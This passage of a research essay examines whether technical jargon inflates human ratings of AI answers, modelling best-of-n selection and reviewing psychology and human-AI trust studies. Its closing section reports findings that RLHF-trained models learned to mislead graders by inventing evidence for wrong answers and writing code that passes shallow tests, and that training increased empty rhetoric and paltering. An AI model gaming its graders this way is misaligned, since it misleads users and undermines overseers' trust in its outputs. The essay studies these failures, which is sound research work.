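gain in jargon = 1.77 × b / √(a² + b² + 1)

Only the 1.77 changes when the number of answers changes. The table compares a grader who responds strongly to quality (a = 1) with one who can barely detect it (a = 0.2), using b = 0.3 for both. The gains are in standard deviations.

| Answers generated | Quality, a = 1 | Jargon, a = 1 | Quality, a = 0.2 | Jargon, a = 0.2 |
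| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| 16 | 1.22 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 2.24 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.91 |

Jargon accounts for only 8% of the variance in ratings from the grader who can barely detect quality. Yet picking the answer this grader rates highest out of 16 raises jargon by half a standard deviation on average, which is more than it raises quality. The average picked answer then has more jargon than about 69% of answers drawn without selection.

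The table also shows that most of the harm comes from the grader's poor judgment of quality rather than from jargon. When a falls from 1 to 0.2, the gain in quality from 16 answers drops by nearly three-quarters, while the gain in jargon increases only from 0.37 to 0.50. If the weaker grader ignored jargon completely (b = 0), the answers would be easier to read, but the gain in quality would rise only from 0.33 to 0.35.

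That conclusion assumes that jargon is unrelated to quality. If their correlation is ρ, the a in the numerator of the quality formula becomes a + bρ, and the variance of the rating also changes. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.3, a correlation of 0.5 would raise the gain in quality to 0.57, because a grader who favours jargon would often choose better answers by accident. A correlation of −0.5 would reduce the gain to 0.09. Below about −0.67, selection would make the answers worse on average. A developer therefore needs to know whether the system uses more jargon when it is right or when it is wrong.

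Collecting more ratings would not remove the bias. Averaging ratings from different graders tends to cancel their random errors, but not a preference they share. If averaging cut the variance of the noise from 1 to 0.1, the weaker graders would produce a gain of 0.74 in quality and 1.10 in jargon. Both gains would more than double, and jargon would still rise about 1.5 times as much as quality.

A developer could test the model by estimating b from individual ratings and then measuring the jargon in the selected answers. If b was clearly positive but jargon did not rise with the number of answers generated, the model would be wrong for that system. One possible reason is that the system's answers to a question all contain about the same amount of jargon, so selecting among them would barely change it. The model also leaves out masking, because it assumes that jargon adds the same amount to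 every answer's rating.

### Technical wording should help empty answers most

The jargon experiments and the first neuroscience experiments suggest that technical wording raises the ratings of empty answers more than those of good ones. Weisberg and colleagues found this pattern among novices in 2008. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues, who added the neuroscience in a separate sentence, found that good and circular explanations gained about equally. The table shows what each result implies for a choice between a good explanation and a circular one. The last column assumes that neuroscience adds 0.88 points to any explanation's rating and that being good rather than circular adds 0.70, as in the first experiment by Fernandez-Duque's team.

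| Which explanation contains neuroscience | Lead of the good explanation, 2008 novices | Lead if both kinds gain equally |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 1.59 | 0.70 |
| Both | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Only the circular one | 0.70 | −0.18 |
| Only the good one | 1.63 | 1.58 |

Among novices in the 2008 study, adding irrelevant neuroscience to both explanations cut the gap between the good and circular ones from 1.59 to 0.74 points, or by about 53%. The neuroscience made circular explanations look better, but on average they still scored 0.70 points lower than good explanations without it (0.16 compared with 0.86).

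An average lead of 0.70 still leaves room for many wrong choices. If ratings follow a bell curve and have the same standard deviation as in the 2015 experiments, about 1.75, a random rating of a plain good explanation would be higher than a random rating of a circular one with neuroscience about 61% of the time. If the circular explanation had no neuroscience either, the figure would be 74%. These estimates are rough because each novice in 2008 saw explanations only with neuroscience or only without it, and never compared the two.

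If neuroscience raises the ratings of good and circular answers equally, it doesn't change the gap between them when both contain it, but a circular answer with neuroscience beats a good one without it by 0.18 points. In the second experiment by Fernandez-Duque's team, neuroscience had a smaller effect (0.48 points) and quality had a larger one (0.80), which would put the good answer without neuroscience 0.32 points ahead. So even without masking, technical wording could mislead graders if only the wrong answer used it.

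The difference matters for AI training because graders often compare two answers from the same system, and both may well be written in the same style. In that case, masking would make the graders' choices less reliable, but an equal increase in both answers' ratings would not.

To test the prediction, researchers could give graders complete and empty answers, each in a plain and a technical version. The prediction would be wrong if technical wording raised the ratings of complete answers at least as much as those of empty ones. The test should also include detailed false answers in both versions, though the psychology doesn't clearly predict how technical wording would affect their ratings. Under the gap-filling account, it would probably raise them little, but it might raise them more if it hides errors that graders could otherwise catch.

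### A little training should not protect graders

These studies predict that irrelevant technical material will sway a grader with a general science degree, or a degree in a neighbouring field, about as much as one with no training. Only graders who know the subject of the question should be much less affected. A semester of cognitive neuroscience made no detectable difference to the students tested in 2008, and irrelevant neuroscience also attracted scientists from other fields. In Eriksson's study, a meaningless equation impressed the most experienced readers of research.

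This prediction has weaker support than the previous one. Väth and colleagues found that neuroscience had less effect on people with more expertise, and their biology and biochemistry students showed almost no preference for the circular explanation with neuroscience. Eriksson's readers with degrees in mathematics, science or technology were not impressed by the equation. Probably few of them were experts on food sharing in the Torres Strait, but apparently they only needed to know enough mathematics to see that the equation was meaningless.

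Having the right degree may therefore matter less than understanding the technical part of the answer. A statistician could grade a medical answer well if its only technical content was a p-value, but might do no better than a layperson if the answer depended on the names of enzymes.

The prediction would be wrong if the effect of technical wording fell steadily as graders' general scientific education increased, even among graders who did not know the terms in the answer. Finding no such decline in a small study would be only weak evidence for the prediction. Suppose technical wording raises ratings by 0.25 standard deviations among untrained graders and half as much among trained ones. Researchers would need about 8,000 people, each giving one rating, to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference with the usual 5% test. They would need fewer people if each gave several ratings.

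### Questions about satisfaction should be swayed more than questions about learning

Most of the students who watched the Dr. Fox film in a 2014 study rated him well but said they had learned nothing. Graders might likewise call a technical answer satisfying but admit, if asked, that it taught them nothing. If so, a developer could reduce the effect of technical wording by asking graders whether they learned anything instead of whether the answer was satisfying.

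But the new question would need careful wording. Rhodes and colleagues found that irrelevant neuroscience strongly raised people's ratings of how well they understood an article but did not help them spot a flaw in the research. People can also misjudge how much they have learned, as Carpenter's students did when they predicted what they would remember from a fluent instructor. Cruz and Lombrozo asked participants to what extent an explanation had taught them something new, and cited earlier evidence that perceived learning makes explanations satisfying. If it does, ratings on a seven-point learning scale might rise along with satisfaction.

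A safer prediction is that graders may be less swayed by jargon if they have to state what they learned. After reading an answer about light from candy, for example, they might have to write down what produces the light. If the answer is empty, they will have only its jargon to write down, and they might then notice that it explained nothing. Cruz and Lombrozo found that answering a question about an explanation roughly halved jargon's effect on satisfaction, though the experiment lacked a control group.

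Researchers could randomly assign graders to rate how satisfying an answer is, rate how much they learned from it, or write down what they learned before rating how much they learned. They should measure the effect of technical wording in standard deviations, because people may use the scales differently. If the effect was as large among graders who wrote first as among those who rated satisfaction, the prediction would be wrong. If it was smaller only among those who wrote first, asking about learning would not be enough on its own. Writing would still do little to protect graders from detailed false answers, since they could easily write down a false mechanism and feel that they had learned something.

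### Side-by-side comparison may strengthen the effect

In Bennett and McLaughlin's meta-analysis, neuroscience had a larger average effect when each person saw versions both with and without it than when each saw only one kind. Seeing both may draw attention to the difference. Graders who compare two answers to the same question see any difference in wording at once, so technical language might influence them more than if they rated each answer alone.

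The evidence is indirect, because people in those experiments often rated explanations one at a time instead of choosing between two. Weisberg and colleagues did ask people to choose in a 2015 study, but called the task somewhat unrealistic because people rarely need to evaluate several explanations of one phenomenon, though graders do so routinely. The study had no group that rated the same explanations one at a time, so it can't show whether choosing made people more easily swayed by neuroscience.

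Comparison can also make real differences in quality easier to see. Yang and colleagues varied the instructions to an AI system to produce legal work at three levels of quality, then asked practising lawyers to judge it. The lawyers' direct comparisons had an average rank correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, while their rubric scores had one of 0.15. The comparisons also took less than half as long as rubric scoring.

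This result counts against the simple claim that comparison makes graders worse, but it doesn't settle the question about jargon. The lawyers were experts, and the rubrics not only applied to one answer at a time but also replaced an overall judgment with separate criteria. The lawyers might have done nearly as well as they did with comparisons if they had given each answer a single overall score. The better answers may also have differed from the worse ones in length or style. If so, a preference for those features would have helped the lawyers recover the intended order.

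In the selection model, comparison could reduce the noise in ratings without changing a or b. Selection would then increase both quality and jargon more than before, in the same proportion. Comparison would make graders relatively more vulnerable to jargon only if it raised b more than a. This seems most likely when graders can easily see which answer is more technical but cannot tell which is correct.

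A direct test would use pairs of equally good answers, one plain and one technical. Some graders would rate the answers one at a time, and others would choose between them. If technical wording raised single ratings by 0.25 standard deviations, the technical answers should win about 57% of the choices even if comparison made no difference. A clearly higher share would support the prediction, and a share of 57% or less would refute it. The test should also include pairs that differ only in quality, since comparison might improve graders' judgment of quality by more than it strengthens the effect of technical wording.

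## What studies of people judging AI answers have found

An ideal test of these predictions would show people correct and wrong AI answers, each in a plain and a technical version. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. Bharadwaj and colleagues came closest in 2025, when they compared people's preferences for AI answers with more and less jargon, but they did not separate correct answers from wrong ones. *Understanding, Challenging, and Demystifying Perceptions of Gig Worker Vulnerabilities* (2025) added expert knowledge of gig work to four of its six experimental conditions, partly because specialist terms can make explanations more satisfying. Its aim was to change how people saw gig workers, not to find out whether people notice errors.

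The other studies give indirect evidence. Researchers added explanations to AI answers, changed the answers' length or format, or compared AI text with human text. Technical words often came with these differences, so it is hard to tell how much the words themselves affected people's judgments.

### Explanations of right and wrong answers

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) had high school graduates each judge eight answers from the AI model DeepSeek R1 to difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Four answers were right and four were wrong. Like graders working beyond their competence, the participants knew some science but probably not enough to check the answers. They earned 25 cents for each correct judgment, on top of a fixed $3, so they had more reason to be accurate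 than most people in the psychology experiments.

The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. The first group saw only the answer. The second also saw the reasoning trace, which is the text the model generates before it answers, and the third saw a summary of the trace. The fourth read an explanation that a different model had written afterwards to argue that the answer was correct. The fifth read arguments for and against the answer. In the table, d′ measures discrimination and is calculated from the published acceptance rates.

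| What people saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | 40.9% |

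People accepted wrong answers most often when they saw the one-sided argument, but only four percentage points more often than people who saw no explanation, with a margin of error of about 14 points either way. They also accepted correct answers 14 points more often than people who saw no explanation.

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments are persuasive but not informative. Their results don't support this well. People who saw the trace accepted correct answers 15 percentage points more often than people who saw none, and accepted wrong answers no more often. The researchers also write in their introduction that these explanations significantly increased false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. In their results, this share is highest among people who saw no explanation. They acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest that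 these people could not tell right answers from wrong ones when they saw only the answer.

Most of the differences could be due to chance. Palod and colleagues report no significance tests, and each group made only about 100 judgments of correct answers and 100 of wrong ones. By a rough calculation, only the 14- and 15-point increases in the share of correct answers accepted are larger than chance would usually produce. The firmest result is that every group did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The groups judged between 54% and 60% of answers correctly, even though they were paid for accuracy.

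The experiment did not isolate the effect of technical wording. A reasoning trace is much longer than a bare answer, and it contains more technical language and more information that might help a reader find the mistake. The results slightly weaken the idea that technical-looking text makes right and wrong answers harder to tell apart, because readers told them apart better with every kind of explanation than with none. A proper test would have included wrong answers with plain explanations.

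The results fit the prediction about training somewhat better. Before seeing each AI answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might work it out given time, or could not solve the problem. Across the five groups, people who knew the solution judged 62% to 80% of answers correctly. Those who thought they might work it out judged 47% to 64% correctly, hardly better than the 47% to 59% among those who could not solve the problem. Partial knowledge helped little, although these figures rely on people's own estimates of what they knew, and some of the groups must have been very small.

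Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They called the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time and the reasoning trace helpful 56.5% of the time. But a different model had written the one-sided argument, so it could not have been a record of how DeepSeek R1 reached the answer. Participants were apparently reporting that the argument made sense to them. They accepted the answer 87% of the time when they found a trace helpful and 36% of the time when they did not. Their judgments were right less often when they found the trace helpful (56%, compared with 67%).

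This fits earlier evidence that irrelevant neuroscience makes people feel they understand more without helping them spot a flaw. But it's unclear which judgment came first, because people may have decided that an answer was right and then called the trace helpful. Some traces may also have been visibly muddled, and Palod and colleagues note that most of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong.

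### Trust in explanations people cannot check

A larger experiment had similar results. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) studied how someone could mislead users by manipulating AI explanations. They showed 205 people 40 questions each, from subjects such as medicine, business, law and mathematics. Each question came with an answer, along with a short explanation written by an AI model. Thirty of the 40 answers were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating.

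In about 65% of cases, people said they had relied on the explanation. In those cases, their trust averaged 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for correct ones, a difference that could be due to chance. When they had relied on their own knowledge, their trust averaged 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for correct ones.

Comparing 4.53 with 4.59 understates how well people could tell wrong answers from correct ones, because someone who recognises a mistake will usually give their own knowledge as the reason for distrusting the answer, which removes that rating from the comparison. If we combine the ratings based on explanations with those based on knowledge, weighted by how common each was, trust averages about 4.52 for wrong answers and 4.91 for correct ones. People could tell the difference to some extent, mainly when they already knew something about the question.

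Participants also trusted wrong answers about a point less on easy questions than on hard ones, as expected if people use their own knowledge to detect errors. Fan and colleagues report that participants with less formal education were more easily misled, which is weak evidence against the prediction that only knowledge of the subject matters. But the questions came from school and university subjects, so better-educated participants may have known more of the answers.

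The explanations differed in their reasoning, evidence, tone and layout, but Fan and colleagues did not vary jargon separately. Citations and statistics tended to raise trust in nearly every field. Equations and proofs raised trust about as much as citations did in mathematics and logic. This resembles Eriksson's finding that a meaningless equation impressed people without mathematical training, although an equation is also a normal part of a good mathematical answer.

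The researchers ranked the combinations of features by how much more people trusted wrong answers than correct ones. Explanations with an equation or proof made up five of the top ten and all of the bottom ten, which is hard to explain if equations have one consistent effect. The ranking is probably mostly noise, since there were 126 combinations with about 65 ratings each.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan, Lombrozo and colleagues (2025) tested how explanations, inconsistencies within them, and sources affected 308 people's reliance on AI answers. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Sources and inconsistencies each made them rely less on incorrect answers. Explanations seem to make people more willing to accept answers in general, whereas noticing an inconsistency gives them a reason to reject a particular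 answer.

*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) describes a preliminary study in which people judged plans from an AI system. Adding explanations did not significantly change their trust when the correctness of the plans stayed the same. This may be because people could follow a plan and see for themselves whether it worked.

Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, found that people overestimate the accuracy of AI answers when they read the model's usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. Similarly, in the 2015 neuroscience experiment, extra length and irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings by about the same amount. A developer who finds that graders like technical answers should therefore check first whether those answers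 are also longer.

Steyvers and colleagues also changed the explanations so that their wording reflected how confident the model was. People's confidence then came closer to the model's, and they got better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Wording can therefore help people judge an answer they cannot check, as long as it varies with the chance that the answer is right. Jargon could help in the same way only if a model used noticeably more or less of it in wrong answers.

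### When people notice the error

Explanations help most when readers can check them. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, with help from an AI model that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw only the model's answers got 48.5% of the questions right. Those who also read its explanations got 72.5% right, better than the model alone. Explanations by human experts helped less, raising accuracy to 55.5%.

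Explanations also helped people overcome the model's mistakes. When the model was wrong, people answered correctly 27.5% of the time with only the AI answer, and more often with AI explanations, though still less than half the time. Since overall accuracy was 72.5%, people must have agreed with the model at least 87% of the time when it was right. An LSAT question contains most of what a reader needs to answer it, so a careful reader can check the explanation against the question. In Goldman's terms, the premises are exoteric, unlike those in an argument about enzymes.

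References to evidence can also expose mistakes. In the second experiment of *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), people judged a chatbot's statements about data, which came with the code behind them, with citations or with neither. Both code and citations led people to rate correct statements as more accurate and incorrect ones as less accurate. Citations lowered the ratings of incorrect statements more than code did, and the researchers suggest that citations made the errors easier to see.

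Code and citations helped people tell accurate statements from inaccurate ones, which is the opposite of masking. Both look technical, so they could have worked as surface cues and made every statement seem more accurate. They probably helped because people could compare them with the statement, which a layperson can't do with a word like "acidogenesis".

An explanation can cite evidence accurately and still interpret it in a misleading way. *Grounded but Misleading* (An, Ng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with messages that a detection system had correctly identified as probable scams. Some explanations said why the message was risky. Others mentioned the same warning signs but made them sound harmless, for example by describing a demand to update account details as a routine security procedure. Twenty-eight people each rated nine explanations from 1 to 5. The table gives the average ratings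 for explanations that cited words the detector had picked out.

| What people rated | Explained the risk | Played down the risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness | 4.27 | 3.00 |
| Clarity | 4.27 | 3.50 |
| Appropriateness | 4.14 | 3.22 |
| Reasoning | 3.92 | 3.14 |
| Reference to specific details in the message | 3.89 | 3.66 |

An and colleagues call the result in the last row a grounding illusion, because people still thought the misleading explanations were based on evidence. But people were asked whether the explanation mentioned specific details in the message, and the misleading ones did, so a high rating was correct. As with the Dr. Fox questionnaire, people may have accurately answered a different question from the one that interested the researchers. The ratings may also have fallen more than the table suggests. In a comparison within the same people, the drop was 0.39 points,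 with a margin of error of about 0.55 either way.

Participants rated the misleading explanations more than a point less helpful than the accurate ones, so they clearly noticed that something was wrong. This weakens the prediction that empty or misleading answers will benefit most from technical-looking material. Citing the detector's evidence raised helpfulness ratings by 0.32 points for misleading explanations and 0.11 for accurate ones. Masking would produce this pattern, but with about 40 ratings of each kind, the difference could easily be chance. The experiment also varied evidence and interpretation, not technical wording, and it used scam messages, which many people can judge for themselves. Two language models that rated the explanations showed a larger gap, marking the misleading ones very low for helpfulness but fairly high for reference to details.

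### False medical answers

People judging medical advice without training are closer to a grader who cannot check the answers. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (Shekar and colleagues, 2025), 300 people without medical training evaluated answers to patients' questions. Doctors on an online health platform had written some of the answers and an AI model the rest. Physicians had classified the AI answers as high or low in accuracy. Participants could not reliably tell the AI answers from the doctors'. They rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers, and were about as willing to follow them.

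The study supports the concern that laypeople can be satisfied with bad technical advice. It provides little evidence about the effect of jargon, because the doctors' and the AI's answers could have differed in length, tone, organisation and detail as well as vocabulary. A busy doctor may write two curt sentences where an AI model writes several careful-sounding paragraphs. The researchers would have needed to compare an inaccurate answer with a version of it in plainer words to find out whether terminology matters.

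Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, varied the format but kept the content much the same. They gave 405 people in Poland two true and two false health texts. Depending on the group, the texts looked like an online article, a conversation with ChatGPT or a post on a discussion forum. People generally rated the true texts as more credible than the false ones, but they found the false texts more credible in the ChatGPT and forum formats than in the article format.

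The format therefore helped false information in particular, much as adding neuroscience helped circular explanations in the 2008 study. But people were probably not responding to signs of expertise, since a forum post had the same kind of effect as a ChatGPT reply. The conversational style of both formats is a more likely cause. The study used only two false texts, one promoting urine therapy and the other claiming that most people with high blood pressure need no medication, so the result might also depend on something peculiar to those claims.

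### Vocabulary, clarity and detail

AI text often has a richer vocabulary than ordinary human writing, and people often find it persuasive. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) compares AI persuaders with people who had a financial incentive to persuade. The AI messages had more difficult words and more elaborate explanations. The researchers suggest that these features may have signalled expertise, but they did not test them separately. The AI's advantage shrank as participants had more exchanges with it, while the human persuaders' effectiveness stayed about the same. Graders who regularly read AI answers might likewise become harder to impress.

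*Just the Facts* (2026) analysed what 1,058 people wrote about conversations in which an AI system had argued against conspiracy theories they believed. Those it persuaded mostly mentioned facts, evidence and logic that addressed their own reasons for believing, and far fewer mentioned trustworthiness or expertise. This is weak evidence against the idea that jargon persuades people, because they may not know what influenced them. For example, a reader who thinks an unfamiliar term supplies a missing piece of the mechanism would probably describe it as evidence.

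Readers can also favor plain wording. PsyPost's *Generative AI simplifies science communication, boosts public trust in scientists* describes an experiment in which 274 Americans read summaries of scientific papers, some written by humans and others by an AI model. The participants found the AI summaries simpler and clearer, and thought the authors more credible and trustworthy. These results are consistent with Bullock's and Oppenheimer's, and with Cruz and Lombrozo's for explanations that already make sense. However, the summaries presumably differed in more than difficulty, and the researchers did not introduce errors into them.

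In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) asked people to choose the more trustworthy of two AI answers, one of which was objectively better. Many chose the worse answer when it was clearer, more detailed or easier to act on. The task closely resembles a grader's comparison, and the results show that seeing both answers does not prevent mistakes. They do not show whether comparing answers makes mistakes more common, since nobody rated the answers one at a time. They also aren't evidence that jargon misleads people, since jargon usually makes an answer less clear.

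People who know a field's vocabulary may use it to catch errors. *CRiDiT* (2026) studied how trust in an AI system changes during use, with tasks that included legal and financial ones. Structure, clarity and tone affected how reliable participants thought the system was, even when its content was correct. One participant complained about inaccurate legal terms and wrote that "misuse of precise terms destroys trust". A layperson would probably have missed the misuse, as the social scientists apparently did when they marked Collins's answers about gravitational waves. The complaint came from only one person, but it fits the prediction that knowledge of the subject matters more than general training.

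People may rely more on surface cues when they judge difficult material. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate several AI models in three rounds. The researchers report that evaluators often confused separate criteria, such as correctness, relevance and consistency. As the tasks became denser, evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted well-written wrong answers. But the researchers changed both the tasks and the evaluation form between rounds, so the new form or fatigue might have caused this shift. They also didn't test how people judge the same answer when it is written in denser language.

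The confusion between criteria is another reason to doubt that scoring each criterion separately would protect graders. A later experiment could vary only an answer's style and test whether its correctness score changes.

Polish can make a text more convincing even when nobody intends to deceive. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), researchers passed scientific texts repeatedly from one AI system to another. Readers found the final version of a cautious text much more convincing than the original, with an average rating of 4.32 compared with 3.28. The rating of an already assertive text rose from 3.62 to 4.15. The AI systems had removed some of the caution as well as improving the style, so the study does not separate the effect of polish from that of confidence. The texts did not have a matching effect on readers' intentions, much as irrelevant neuroscience in an explanation affects satisfaction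 more than agreement.

Asking people whether they learned anything may not protect them from detailed falsehoods. In the experiments reported in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), an AI system argued either for or against a conspiracy theory. People who heard the case for it rated the AI 6.15 out of 10 for giving them information that was new to them, compared with 5.14 among those who heard the case against. The group that heard the case for the theory also rated the AI's arguments stronger (4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84).

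A false claim can easily seem more informative than a true one, because nobody has heard an invented fact before. This weakens the suggestion that graders should report whether an answer taught them something, at least when the answer is detailed and wrong. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because participants had picked theories they already found partly credible, so the AI agreed with one group and contradicted the other.

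### Whether training on ratings produces such text

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) tested whether training on ratings makes wrong answers harder to catch. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the usual name for training with a reward model. The researchers compared how models answered questions about long passages and wrote programs before and after this training. People had three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct.

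Training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. These people could have checked the answers with enough time, so the problem may be worse for graders who could not check them at all.

Wen and colleagues found that in the question task, the trained model selected or invented evidence for wrong answers and argued for them more consistently. In the programming task, it produced programs that passed the simple tests people were likely to run but failed on other inputs. Its programs were also less readable, which makes checking harder, as jargon does. The study supports the general prediction that training can teach models to exploit what graders miss, but it doesn't show that jargon is how this happens. The models were also small and are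 now old, so the increases of 24 and 18 points aren't reliable estimates for current systems.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) studies AI systems using Frankfurt's idea of bullshit as talk that is indifferent to truth. It reports that RLHF increased every kind of bullshit measured. One kind was empty rhetoric, which the paper links to the pseudo-profound statements in Pennycook's experiments. Others were weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true.

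The increase in empty rhetoric supports the argument from psychology, because training would be expected to produce it if graders rewarded answers that sound good and contain little. But empty rhetoric need not be technical. A vague promise of "a holistic solution for your needs" uses only words that a customer could define. Paltering and unverified claims also increased, which suggests that the models learned several ways to please people, and impressive wording may be a minor one.

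Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, come closest to linking graders' preferences to particular words. AI models use words such as "delve" and "intricate" far more than people do. Juzek and Ward used Meta's Llama model to identify words whose overuse might come from learning from human feedback. They then imitated the feedback process by having people choose between versions of a text with and without such words. People systematically preferred the versions with these words.

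This experiment isolates wording better than the others, and it supports one step in the argument, that people's choices can favour particular words and training can then make a model use them more. Its result seems to conflict with Oppenheimer's finding that long words lower opinions of an author, but Oppenheimer's altered essays were full of long words, while a text can contain "intricate" once or twice and still read well.

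Most readers can define "delve" and "intricate", so these words are not jargon. They may appeal because they sound educated, or because they belong to a style people associate with careful writing. Juzek and Ward also point out that the people who give feedback on a model may have different expectations from its users. A word that pleased graders when it was rare may irritate users once it appears in every answer, and a grader who sees one pair of texts at a time cannot notice the repetition.
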